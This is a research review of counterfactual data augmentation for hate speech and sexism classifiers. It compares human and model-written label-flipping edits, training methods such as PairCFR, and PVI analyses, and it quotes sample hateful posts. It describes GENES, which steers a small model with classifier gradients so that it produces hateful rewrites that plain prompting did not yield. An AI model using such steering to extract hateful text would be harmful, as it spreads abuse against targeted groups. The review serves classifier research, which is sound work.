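Joshi and He experimented on two tasks, neither of which is harm detection. One was natural language inference, which Kaushik and colleagues also used. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Joshi and He sorted crowd workers' edits by type, such as swapping a word (a lexical edit), inserting or deleting words, or adding a negation. They then trained models on one type of edit and tested them on the others.

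On inference, a model trained on originals and insertions scored 67.8% on lexical edits, against 75.2% for a model trained on the same amount of unedited data from SNLI, a standard inference collection. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, with these average accuracies:

| Training data | Lexical edits | Insertions | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
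| Unedited only | 75.1% | 71.4% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Originals and lexical edits | 81.8% | 74.0% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Originals and insertions | 71.1% | 79.0% | 57.8% | 68.8% |

Training on each type of edit helped most on test cases of the same type. Training on insertions again hurt performance on lexical edits and negations, although the nine-point drop on negations is only about seven of 80 test cases. Training on lexical edits helped on every type in this repeat, so training on a narrow set of edits can hurt but doesn't always.

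Making edits a smaller share of the training data also helped. These training sets had 1,400 examples, half of them edits. With about 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edits, the model trained with insertions scored 80.4% on lexical edits, slightly above the 79.9% for the model trained on unedited data.

Adding new types of edit helped more than adding more edits without controlling their type. With the total held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset from other sources, rose as the researchers added more types of edit. The edited SNLI data beat unedited data of the same size only below about 2,000 examples. On question answering, the edits roughly matched unedited data at about 1,000 examples, and further edits lowered the score on an outside test. Workers presumably kept making the same few kinds of change.

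A better pretrained model also had less to gain from the edits. They raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa may already use many of the features that the edits teach, in which case the edits only make it lose the others.

The edits also strengthened two existing shortcuts. In inference data, a second sentence containing a word such as "not" often contradicts the first, and the share of such sentences that were contradictions was even higher in the edited data. On two sets of examples where this rule fails, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% and from 63.3% to 55.7%. The other shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if nearly all its words appear there. The edits made that pattern more common in the training data, but the behavioural test could not show much because models trained with and without the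 edits both scored below 10% on it.

The more recent *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports a similar result for English, where machine-written edits consistently lowered inference models' accuracy on edits written by people. Training on several languages together raised that accuracy for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and the edits generally helped with topic classification.

### What this means for hate speech

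An editor can make the post "Immigrants are parasites and should be driven out of this town" harmless by replacing "Immigrants" with "Mosquitoes". This edit flips the label but leaves the insult and the call for expulsion in place.

Suppose 100 hateful training texts include 40 with the phrase "driven out", and editors change only the group in each one. The 100 edited texts are harmless, and 40 of them still contain the phrase. Because the phrase is now equally common in hateful and harmless texts, the classifier can't use it to distinguish them, although it was part of the harm. The classifier could then miss a post saying that "the families in the hostel on Mill Road" should be driven out, because the post names no group that the classifier recognizes.

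Ordinary harmless posts reduce the damage. If the training set also has 100 of them, and two contain "driven out", then 40 of the 82 texts with the phrase are hateful, or 49%, compared with 33% of the whole set. The phrase still helps predict hate, but without the edits, 40 of the 42 texts containing it would have been hateful, or 95%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that edits work better for film reviews than for inference because fewer features decide whether a review is favourable, so an edit covers a larger share of them. Hate speech is probably closer to inference, since it includes threats, slurs, stereotypes and veiled contempt. That would fit Sen and colleagues' finding that varied edits cause fewer false alarms, though they did not measure how much of the harm each edit covered.

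Developers sometimes leave a feature unedited on purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety filter whose training data include pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a topic, use similar vocabulary and differ only in intent. This should stop the filter from blocking a question merely because it mentions malware. But if some of that vocabulary is itself evidence of bad intent, the filter learns from the pairs to discount that evidence too. The training data also include ordinary harmless prompts, which should restore some of the weight the filter gives to those words.

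### Training methods that use the pairs differently

More varied edits cost money, so several groups have tried to make better use of the edits they already have. Fan and colleagues call the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and add two penalties to ordinary training. The first applies when rescaling the classifier's scores would improve its fit to the originals alone or to the edits alone, which favours features that predict the label in both. The second penalises any difference between an original and its edit in the part of their internal representations that has no effect on the prediction.

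In the linear model, the originals are worth using separately because a classifier trained on them alone relies on the topic word but also uses the threat, which a classifier trained on edited insults does not use. The best blend of the two classifiers' weights classifies 78.3% of new examples correctly, compared with 76.0% and 72.6% for the two separately.

The penalties raised average out-of-domain accuracy for film reviews by 1.4 to 3.7 points with human edits and by 1.0 to 5.9 points with automatic ones. For inference, the gains were 1.2 to 1.7 points. One reviewer wrote that a film is "predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa classified this as negative when trained on edits without the penalties, and as positive when trained with them.

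The size of some of these gains depends on the baseline. The group's shorter conference paper, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023), also reports 90.1% for BERT with the penalties on human-edited reviews, but it reports 89.0% for plain training instead of 88.4%, which reduces the gain from 1.7 points to 1.1.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts each original and its edit in the same training batch and adds a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. A model needs only the edited words to separate a text from its own edit. It can also use the rest of the text to separate that text from others in the batch, so unedited features become somewhat useful again.

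PairCFR raised average out-of-domain accuracy across four models by 0.8 to 2.2 points for sentiment and 1.2 to 3.0 points for inference, compared with plain training on the same human edits. The next table gives the inference results for three of these models. SBERT is a smaller model designed for comparing sentences. The negation test is one of the five tests in the average.

| Model and test | Unedited data | Edits, plain training | Edits, PairCFR |
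|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average | 52.4% | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| BERT, negation | 41.0% | 35.4% | 39.2% |
| RoBERTa, average | 64.7% | 63.8% | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa, negation | 52.5% | 45.8% | 55.2% |
| SBERT, average | 50.9% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| SBERT, negation | 45.2% | 35.1% | 37.3% |

PairCFR had the best average score for all three models, but only RoBERTa regained all of the negation score it had lost through plain training on edits. The contrastive loss may also explain more of the improvement than the edits do. A rival method that used a contrastive loss with paraphrased originals instead of edits averaged 65.9% with RoBERTa, within a point of PairCFR.

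There is less evidence on harm. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied contrastive training to the sexism data of Samory and colleagues, with edits by GPT-4o-mini. The training moved each text's representation closer to that of a copy with unimportant words blanked out, and further from that of the label-flipping edit. Accuracy on an outside data set was 83.4%, compared with 83.1% for human edits with plain training and 81.0% for no edits. With three runs, a 0.3-point lead is too small to show that the training method helped, and accuracy doesn't separate missed sexism from false alarms.

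Another approach is to ask the model about both texts at once. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge single chatbot responses and to choose which of two responses meets a criterion. One language model wrote a label-flipped version of each response, and a second checked it. Compared with training on single responses alone, this raised macro-F1 from 89.4 to 91.3 on a test for criminal content and from 88.6 to 89.6 on one for unsafe responses. The test responses came from the same sources as the training data, so these gains may not carry over to the out-of-domain texts on which partial edits hurt performance.

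## The direct comparison of human and model edits

People wrote most of the edits described so far, which is slow and, for hate speech, unpleasant. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues gave language models the same sexist and hateful originals that people had edited, then compared classifiers trained on the models' edits with those trained on the human edits. On outside data, human edits helped most for hate speech, and a mixture of human and model edits helped most for sexism. ChatGPT's edits also helped, but edits from two smaller models did not, mainly because most of those edits left the harm in the text. People had checked only the human edits, so part of the human advantage may come from the checking.

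### The originals and the three generators

The original texts came from Samory and colleagues' sexism data and Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech data. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built the first generator, Polyjuice, by further training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user enters a sentence and can add one of eight codes for the type of change, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete". Given "It is great for kids", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". Users can't specify the label, so an edit of a sexist text may or may not remove the sexism.

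The other two generators, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT, follow written instructions. Flan-T5 is an open model from Google. Sen and colleagues ran a version with 0.8 billion parameters because their hardware could not handle a larger one. For ChatGPT, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Both models received a prompt based on the crowd workers' instructions, which asked them to remove as much hate speech as possible with as few changes as possible. Its example was a tweet calling it weird when girls have ugly handwriting or boys have good handwriting. The bad answer replaced "girls" and "boys" with "people", while the good answer kept both words and changed the opinion. The paper's appendix gives this prompt for both tasks but includes no prompt for making a harmless text hateful, which nearly half of the hate speech edits required.

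Sen and colleagues requested three edits of each original from ChatGPT and Flan-T5 and picked one at random. They paid OpenAI $162.22 in total, which also covered ChatGPT's labels for about 102,000 test texts. Samory and colleagues paid people 20 cents per edit, and the same number of edits would have cost about $8,100 at that rate.

The table shows how many training originals had a usable edit from each source.

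| Source of edits | Sexist made harmless | Hateful made harmless | Harmless made hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals available | 1,244 | 6,503 | 5,759 |
| People | 648 | 6,503 | 5,759 |
| ChatGPT | 1,242 | 6,409 | 5,679 |
| Flan-T5 | 1,141 | 6,065 | 5,130 |
| Polyjuice | 691 | 3,277 | 3,381 |

Sen and colleagues treated a model's edit as usable unless it was empty, an exact copy of the original, or a ChatGPT reply containing the phrase "As a language model", which often signals a refusal. They gave every usable edit the opposite label to its original without reading it. They reasoned that someone who automates the writing also wants to avoid the work of checking it.

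### Training and test data

For each task, Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on six training sets. One contained only originals, four combined originals with edits from a single source, and the sixth combined originals with a random mix of edits from all four sources. The sets were all the same size, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, so no classifier had the advantage of more data.

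Edits made up half of each hate speech set and a quarter of each sexism set, the same shares as in the 2022 study. People had written no sexist edits, so the researchers used only harmless model edits too. They trained each classifier five times.

The sets also differed in their originals, because each drew its pairs only from the originals that its source had managed to edit. The Polyjuice classifier therefore learned from a narrower selection. Sen and colleagues accepted this because someone building a classifier would face the same limit.

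The out-of-domain tests for sexism used three collections of about 30,000 posts in total from other research groups, and the 509 HateCheck cases about women. The tests for hate speech used four collections with about 66,000 posts, half of them from Reddit, and all of HateCheck. Hateful or sexist posts made up 11% to 48% of the collections, so most of these tests were closer than HateCheck to the proportion on a real platform.

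### Which edits helped

On in-domain data, the classifiers trained with human edits had a lower macro-F1 than those trained on originals alone, as in the earlier studies. On outside data, they scored higher in almost every test. Human edits gave the best average for hate speech, and the mix of human and model edits gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits improved on the originals for both tasks, while Polyjuice's and Flan-T5's edits gave poor results. Two other types of classifier, an SVM and Flan-T5 itself, showed broadly the same pattern, though Flan-T5 made better use of the weaker edits than RoBERTa did.

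Sen and colleagues call ChatGPT's edits "a close second" to the human ones. Their significance tests suggest a wider gap for hate speech. They used McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the texts that only one of them gets right. If the first classifier alone is right on b texts and the second alone on c texts, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The sum b + c is always at least as large as the gap between b and c, so the statistic can't exceed that gap. The difference in the number of correct answers is therefore at least as large as the statistic. For human edits against ChatGPT edits on hate speech, the five runs gave statistics from 3,278 to 17,745 on about 70,000 texts, so the accuracy of the two classifiers differed by at least 4.7 percentage points in one run and by at least 12 to 25 points in the other four.

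Both descriptions can be right. The significance test counts every post equally, and nearly half the posts came from Reddit, so a large gap on Reddit would dominate the result. The same gap would have much less effect on the average macro-F1, which gives each test set equal weight. For sexism, the minimum gap between human and ChatGPT edits was below five points in four of the five runs, which fits "a close second" better.

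The sexism mix beat ChatGPT's edits by a statistically significant margin in four out of five runs, which is surprising given its makeup. Sen and colleagues drew edits in proportion to how many each source had supplied, so only about one in six came from a person. Half came from Polyjuice and Flan-T5, whose edits had done badly by themselves.

ChatGPT could also label posts directly when given a definition and some examples in a prompt, and it often outperformed the trained classifiers, especially on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues warn that the older test sets may have been in its training data, since it did much worse on a sexism collection from 2023. It also often failed to follow the required answer format, including in 52% of cases on the Reddit collection. The researchers counted those answers as "not hateful" but report that excluding them did not change the results significantly.

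The paper reports no false positive rates for any of these classifiers, although the 2022 study found that human edits raised both macro-F1 and false positives. ChatGPT's edits could well have the same effect, or a stronger one. They removed identity terms from hate speech more often than the human edits did, and for sexism both sources mostly deleted gender words. ChatGPT deleted them even though the good answer in its prompt kept "girls" and "boys".

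### How much each source changed

Sen and colleagues measured the size of each edit by its edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the edit. They also used SBERT to measure similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning.

| Source | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
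|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

One of the sexist originals was "I do not like female engineering teachers". Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers", which made the sentence ungrammatical without making it less sexist. ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", which is harmless but took six changes, whereas deleting "female" would have taken one.

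The figures for sexism only partly support Sen and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT changes too much, the other two models change too little, and people find the right balance. People changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5 did, yet their edits removed the sexism and most of Flan-T5's probably did not. Whether the editor changes the words that make the text harmful matters more than how many words change. The similarity scores reflect this a little better than the word counts do, because the human edits were less similar to the originals than Flan-T5's were.

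The length of ChatGPT's edits is also a drawback. An edit that rewrites the whole sentence may change its tone, grammar and length as well, and a classifier can then use any of these to tell harmless texts from hateful ones. For example, ChatGPT's polite rewrite of a blunt, sexist tweet differs from the original in politeness as well as in sexism.

### Pointwise V-information

Sen and colleagues scored each edit by its pointwise V-information (PVI) to find out which edits a classifier could learn from. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced PVI, which measures how much a text helps a particular type of model predict the text's recorded label. The V stands for the type of model, because models differ in what information they can use. For example, an encrypted post contains as much information as the plain version, but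 BERT can't use it.

To calculate the score, a researcher trains two copies of the model. The first learns from the texts and their labels. The second learns from the same labels but sees an empty string in place of every text, so it can learn only how common each label is. For a text x with the recorded label y,

PVI = log₂ p(y given x) − log₂ p(y given no text)

where each p is the probability that the relevant copy assigns to the recorded label.

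Suppose half of the training texts are hateful, so the copy without text gives "hateful" a probability of 0.5. An edit has the recorded label "hateful", but the copy with text gives that label a probability of only 0.25. The PVI is log₂ 0.25 − log₂ 0.5 = −2 − (−1) = −1 bit. The score is negative because the recorded label is less probable with the text than without it. If the copy with text had given the label a probability of 1, the score would have been +1 bit, the highest possible when both labels are equally common.

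Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the texts with the lowest PVI scores in two widely used language datasets had wrong labels, so builders can use PVI to look for labeling errors. They also found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use in a popular hate speech dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset may miss hate speech that uses none of those words.

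Sen and colleagues first used PVI to check whether training on edits made the outside test sets easier to classify. When RoBERTa was trained only on original posts, the average score on these sets was −0.05 for sexism and −0.19 for hate speech. These negative averages mean that, by this measure, the classifier would have done slightly better by ignoring the posts and relying on how common each label was in training. When the training set included the mixed edits, the averages rose to 0.10 and 0.17. PVI assumes that training and test data come from the same source, so the researchers treat these figures as a rough guide.

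They then scored the edits within the training data, and those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 came out lowest. These examples are from their lists of the highest and lowest scores:

| Original | Edit | Source | Recorded label | PVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men are more willing to take risks than women | "more" becomes "less" | Flan-T5 | not sexist | −1.91 |
| women sportscasters bug me | women sportscasters don't bug me | Flan-T5 | not sexist | −1.66 |
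| Women have more intuition than men. | a statement that intuition varies from person to person | ChatGPT | not sexist | 1.03 |
| My neighbour is from africa. | My neighbor is a filthy African. | ChatGPT | hateful | 1.01 |
| corona is a cancer on the world | "a cancer" becomes "a filthy disease", with the rest reworded | ChatGPT | hateful | 1.01 |

The first edit reverses a stereotype, but the result is still a stereotype, so its label is wrong and its low score is a useful warning. The second edit also has a low score, but most readers would probably accept its label. The classifier seems to have learned that a sentence about women sportscasters is sexist, and a general edit like this one would help correct that.

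The last example has the opposite problem. Calling a virus filthy is not hate speech, so the label is wrong, but the score is nearly the maximum. All five of the top-scoring hate speech edits came from ChatGPT and contained the word "filthy". The classifier had presumably learned to treat the word as a sign of hate, which would explain the high score. PVI can reveal isolated label errors, but it will miss errors that follow a pattern the classifier has learned. Deleting the lowest-scoring edits without checking them would remove the example about sportscasters and keep the mislabelled one about the virus.

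### What the regression found

Sen and colleagues used linear regression to relate an edit's score to its source, size, similarity to the original and type of change, estimating the effect of each property on the score when the others stay the same. They analyzed 498 sexism edits and 4,606 hate speech edits. Each model's coefficient is the estimated difference in score between its edits and human edits.

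| Property of the edit | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice wrote it | −0.295 | −0.127 |
| Flan-T5 wrote it | −0.287 | −0.102 |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 0.018 (not significant) | 0.060 |
| It deletes a gender word | 0.139 | not tested |
| It adds a gender word | −0.248 | not tested |
| Closer in meaning to the original | −0.074 | −0.008 (weak evidence) |
| More words changed | −0.051 (weak evidence) | 0.012 |

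The regression's baseline values, 1.26 and 1.74, are higher than any score the edits received, so the researchers seem to have rescaled the scores first. The coefficients are therefore probably not in bits, and the two columns may be on different scales. The signs and the comparisons within a column are still informative.

For sexism, edits that deleted a gender word were easier to learn. Sen and colleagues suggest that a text without a gender word no longer seems to concern sexism, which makes it trivial to classify. Edits that added a gender word were harder. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 often replaced one gender word with another and left the text sexist, as when Polyjuice changed "women should not cut men's hair" to "men shouldn't cut men's hair". Edits that stayed close to the original's meaning were also harder, perhaps because they had not removed the sexism.

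Hate speech edits with the recorded label "hateful" were easier to learn if they added an identity term, probably because people and models often add a group's name to make a text hateful. The researchers warn that effective edits therefore tend to strengthen the association between identity terms and harm, which can increase false alarms.

ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to learn than the human ones but gave worse results on outside data. Sen and colleagues suggest that the human edits were more useful because they were of middling difficulty. This is plausible, since a classifier learns little from a sentence it can recognise by the word "filthy". However, testing it would require training separate classifiers on easy and middling edits, which they did not do. The properties in the regression explain only 47% of the variation in scores for sexism and 29% for hate speech.

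### Edits that kept their old label

The clearest evidence about the models' edits comes from two of the researchers, who independently labelled 600 of them, 100 from each generator for each task, without seeing the originals. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had failed to flip the label. ChatGPT failed on 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits, so the other two generators must have failed about four times out of five on average.

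The damage depends on how many edits are in the training set. If the failure rates in the sample hold for all the edits, these are the resulting shares of wrong labels:

| | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT edits with a wrong label | 14% | 42% |
| Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits with a wrong label, average | 79% | 84% |
| Share of the whole training set, ChatGPT | 3.5% | 21% |
| Share of the whole training set, Polyjuice or Flan-T5 | 20% | 42% |

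These errors are worse than random label noise because each one is paired with a nearly identical original that has the opposite label. If "I do not like female engineering teachers" is labeled sexist and the same sentence with "managers" is labeled not sexist, the classifier can only learn from the pair that "engineering" makes a sentence sexist.

The table also makes the success of the sexism mix harder to explain. Given how many edits each source supplied, more than four in ten edits in the mix were probably still sexist but labelled harmless. Greater variety may have made up for this. Alternatively, the errors may have partly offset a fault in the human edits. People mostly removed the gender word, which taught the classifier to treat gender words as a sign of sexism. The failed edits often kept a gender word and were labelled harmless, which would have weakened that rule and perhaps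 reduced false positives. False positive rates would show whether this happened.

### Refusals that became hate speech

ChatGPT sometimes refused when asked to make a harmless text hateful. The search for "As a language model" found only the refusals that contained that exact phrase, and the rest went into the training data with the label "hateful". Of the five hate speech edits with the lowest PVI, four were refusals. One was an apology that ended with a call for "a more inclusive and tolerant society". The lowest score, −4.38, implies that the classifier gave the label "hateful" a probability of about 2%.

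Sen and colleagues don't say how many refusals remained, but their filter seems to have removed few, since 5,679 of the 5,759 harmless originals still had a supposedly hateful edit from ChatGPT. They note that ChatGPT often refused to edit one text and complied with another under the same prompt.

Refusals may also explain why ChatGPT failed three times as often on hate speech as on sexism. The sexism edits only had to remove harm, whereas about half of the hate speech edits had to add it. If ChatGPT removed hatred as reliably as it removed sexism, it must have failed in roughly 70% of the cases where it had to add hatred. This is only an estimate, because the hand check does not separate edits that add hatred from edits that remove it. Some of those failures would also be mild or misdirected insults, like the one about the virus, rather than refusals.

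A few refusals would do little harm, because a classifier can learn to recognise their stock phrases without changing how it treats ordinary posts. If there were many, it could learn to associate phrases like "hate speech is harmful" or "respect and kindness" with hate. It might then flag posts that object to hate speech, which HateCheck shows classifiers already tend to misclassify.

### Who wrote the edits and who checked them

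Sen and colleagues compared human edits, which annotators had checked in both data sets, with unchecked model edits. This is a fair comparison of two ways to build a training set, one with people and one fully automatic. It can't show that people write better edits, because the checking could also explain a difference in results. The researchers acknowledge this and call their results a conservative estimate of what model edits can do.

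A comparison with unchecked human edits would help separate the effects. For sexism, annotators rejected only 2.3% of the human edits, so skipping the check would probably have changed little. The rejection rate for ChatGPT's edits was 14%, which suggests that people flip the label more reliably, although different people judged the two sets.

The other comparison uses model edits that have been checked, and checking would have been practical for ChatGPT. Removing the 42% of its hate speech edits that failed would have left about 7,000. If refusals were as common as estimated above, probably fewer than 2,000 of these would have been hateful, so the researchers might have had to request more hateful edits.

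Wu and colleagues had made this second comparison for other tasks. They noted that Polyjuice could work automatically, but they tested it with people checking its edits. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the edits kept the original's label, so they had crowd workers label them. The workers saw each original with three edits and rejected any edits that were not fluent. *AutoCAD* (2022) also notes that people must label Polyjuice's output because the program does not target a particular label.

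Polyjuice's edits were useful with those human labels. Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews on either 6,000 original reviews or 4,000 originals and 2,000 edits.

| Test data | Originals only | Originals and Polyjuice edits |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from the training source | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| Twitter, first collection | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Twitter, second collection | 84.8% | 86.4% |
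| Yelp reviews | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews | 86.5% | 89.7% |

Polyjuice also compared its model's edits for natural language inference with those that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had written from scratch. Once people had checked the model's edits, they worked as well as the human-written ones or better, so the human advantage disappeared for that task at least. Producing the checked edits took people about 70% less effort.

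This may not carry over to hate speech. Inference edits are usually small factual changes, such as moving a surfboard from "beneath" a man to "next to" him. Wu and colleagues also chose which words Polyjuice should replace, after a pilot in which random edits helped no more than the same amount of ordinary data. For inference, they used fewer than a tenth as many edits as originals, and warned that using equal numbers could hurt performance by reducing the variety of words. Sen and colleagues trained on equal numbers for hate speech, and used Polyjuice without the checks or targeting that Wu and colleagues had relied on.

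Checking the edits is also an uncertain process. *Learning from the Worst* recorded only moderate agreement between annotators on subtle hate, and some of the 600 edits that "failed" may have had originals with disputable labels. The two readers did not label any human edits, so it is unknown how many of those they would have rejected. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) reports a related problem with inference edits. Human judges decided that every edit in its sample had flipped the label, while language models found fewer flips. The paper suggests that inserted keywords may have swayed the human judges.

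The hate speech editors also had more training and practice than the crowd workers who edited the sexist texts, and they were told to vary their targets and methods. ChatGPT's prompt asked for small, realistic changes and did not mention variety. Human edits were outright better only for hate speech, where the editors were better prepared, so the result may depend on who writes the edits. Giving ChatGPT the annotators' full instructions might have narrowed the gap.

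### The age of the generators

All three generators date from 2023 or earlier. Sen and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-4 because of cost, did not try to optimise their prompts, and found several larger open models too slow or too demanding for their hardware. The failure rates of Polyjuice and a small Flan-T5 are a poor guide to what a builder would get today. The ChatGPT figures are more relevant because they come from a general model following plain instructions, but newer models have long since surpassed that one too. Later work on edits, such as *iFlip* (2026), uses Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but tests them on film reviews, news and inference rather than hate speech.

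A more capable model should be better at finding the words that make a text harmful and changing only those. It won't necessarily refuse less often, because whether a model will write hateful text depends on its safety training as well as its ability. A newer model could therefore be better at making hateful texts harmless and still produce too few edits that make harmless texts hateful.

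## Newer methods for having models write the edits

In the 2023 comparison, 42% of ChatGPT's hate speech edits kept their old label, probably because ChatGPT often would not add hate to a harmless text. To avoid this problem, researchers have since tried steering a small open model towards hateful wording while it writes, and asking models only to remove hate. There is still little evidence that either method produces better training data than people do. A Dutch study concluded that identity swaps improved fairness when made by simpler methods but not when written by a language model, although its results show better average fairness with both. Two studies from 2026 deal with a later step, testing whether the trained classifier still relies on a shortcut.

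### How GENES writes a hateful edit

*Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced GENES, which rewrites harmless comments as hateful ones. It uses Flan-T5-Large, a version of the small model whose edits did badly in 2023. When the researchers only prompted this model for hate speech, it mostly returned the original comment with trivial changes. GENES therefore generates many candidate rewrites, scores each one and steers the model's choice of words.

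Each round starts with a rewrite from Flan-T5, which gets the score

g = p^β₁ × (B^0.75 × W^0.25)^β₂

Here p is the probability of hate according to a separate RoBERTa classifier. B is BERTScore, which measures how similar the text is in meaning to the original, and W is BLEU-2, which measures their overlap in words and word pairs. The exponents β₁ and β₂ set how much hatefulness and similarity count, and setting both to 10 worked best. Researchers call this approach energy-based sampling because they define the score through an "energy", a penalty that is low for texts with the desired properties.

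GENES accepts the rewrite with probability

min(1, g(new) × P(current | new) / (g(current) × P(new | current)))

where "current" is the last accepted text and P is the probability that Flan-T5 would turn one text into the other. If the two P values are equal, GENES always accepts a rewrite with a higher score, and it accepts one with half the current score half the time. Accepting some worse texts keeps the search from getting stuck. After 25 or 40 rounds, depending on the experiment, GENES returns the text with the highest score.

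If GENES used the score alone, it could select a very hateful rewrite that had lost the original's meaning. Suppose one rewrite has p = 0.9, B = 0.86 and W = 0.2, and another has p = 0.6, B = 0.91 and W = 0.4. The first scores nearly seven times as high. GENES therefore also sets a minimum BERTScore, which was 0.875 in the first experiment, and so rejects the first rewrite despite its higher score.

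A strict minimum leads to many rejections, so GENES also steers Flan-T5 as it writes. Before each word, GENES calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to Flan-T5's internal state would most increase p. It then shifts the state slightly in that direction. A penalty limits how much this changes Flan-T5's word probabilities, which helps keep the text readable.

Van Supranes and colleagues tried to turn 300 harmless Reddit comments into explicit hate speech using GENES and four methods with fewer of its steps. In the table, an edit counts as flipped if either the RoBERTa classifier or GPT-4o-mini judged it abusive.

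| Method | Steps used | Abusive, by the classifier | Toxic or possibly toxic, by GPT-4o-mini | Flipped and still similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | prompt only | 11% | 4% | 12% |
| CASPer | gradients | 61% | 36% | 12% |
| Block M&M | score | 83% | 44% | 22% |
| Restricted Block M&M | score and minimum similarity | 54% | 28% | 36% |
| GENES | all three | 50% | 26% | 42% |

GENES had the best balance, but more than half of its edits failed. The classifier's figures are also inflated, because the same kind of classifier guided the search. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the writing, labeled only about half as many texts as abusive. Many of the successful edits were insults rather than hate speech. For example, "You could just stay in your state" became "You could stay in your own state and be dumb", which attacks no group.

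### GENES edits as training data

For the second experiment, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 1,000 hateful and 4,000 harmless comments from CADD, the same Reddit collection, and then added 800 machine-written hateful texts. They tested the classifiers on CADD and on two Twitter collections, AbuseEval and LatentHate, from which they drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts. The comparison included no human edits, so it doesn't show whether GENES closes the gap that Sen and colleagues found. These are the macro-F1 scores for the main methods:

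| Added texts | CADD | AbuseEval | LatentHate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.735 |
| Flan-T5, prompting | 0.812 | 0.729 | 0.585 | 0.709 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompting | 0.826 | 0.739 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| GENES | 0.830 | 0.750 | 0.578 | 0.719 |
| GENES, guided by LatentHate | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.654 | 0.745 |

GENES scored highest on CADD and AbuseEval in the main experiment, although its lead on CADD over training without added texts was negligible. It scored much lower than that baseline on LatentHate, and lower on average. The reported precision and recall imply that GENES raised the false positive rate from about 39% to about 70% on LatentHate, and from about 12% to 23% on AbuseEval, even though macro-F1 improved on AbuseEval.

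Van Supranes and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each collection defines harm. AbuseEval contains many general insults, such as "you're a clown", which resemble the edits. LatentHate's definition requires an attack on a social group, which the edits often lacked. A classifier that learns from the edits that any insult is hateful will raise false alarms on LatentHate.

The change in class balance probably contributed as well. The added texts raised the hateful share of the training data from 20% to 31%, which tends to make a classifier flag more texts, both hateful and not. Every method in the experiment raised recall and lowered precision on both Twitter collections, as expected from such a shift. The researchers didn't test adding 800 real hateful comments instead, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the edits.

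In a follow-up run, they guided GENES with a classifier trained on LatentHate. This produced the only average higher than that of the classifier trained without added texts. But LatentHate was then no longer a truly out-of-domain test, because its labels had shaped the training data. A builder with labelled posts from the target platform could also train on them directly.

### Asking only for harmless edits

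A cautious model is more likely to agree to remove hate from a text than to add it. The Centre for Digital Policy's *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* (2024) summarises a conference paper by Arjumand Younus, M Atif Qureshi and Simon Caton, who report that classifiers trained with model-written edits can outperform those trained with human ones. In *AI and Content Moderation for Online Hate Speech*, Younus explains that the models only rewrote hateful texts as harmless ones, never the reverse, and that a mixture of ChatGPT's and Polyjuice's edits could outperform the human edits. That account describes the tests only as "standard hate speech datasets" and gives no margins, so it can't be used to estimate how often or by how much model-written edits outperform human ones.

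Editing in only one direction may explain part of the difference from the 2023 result. In that comparison, ChatGPT did much better when it only had to remove harm, failing on 14% of its sexism edits, and a mixture of human and model edits gave the best results.

ChatGPT also had more freedom in how it rewrote the texts. Younus argues that human editors who change as little as possible often leave some of the offensive content in. A full rewrite is more likely to be correctly labelled harmless. However, if every rewrite is harmless, a classifier can learn to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign that a text is harmless. Adding only harmless texts also lowers the share of hate in the training set, which tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses.

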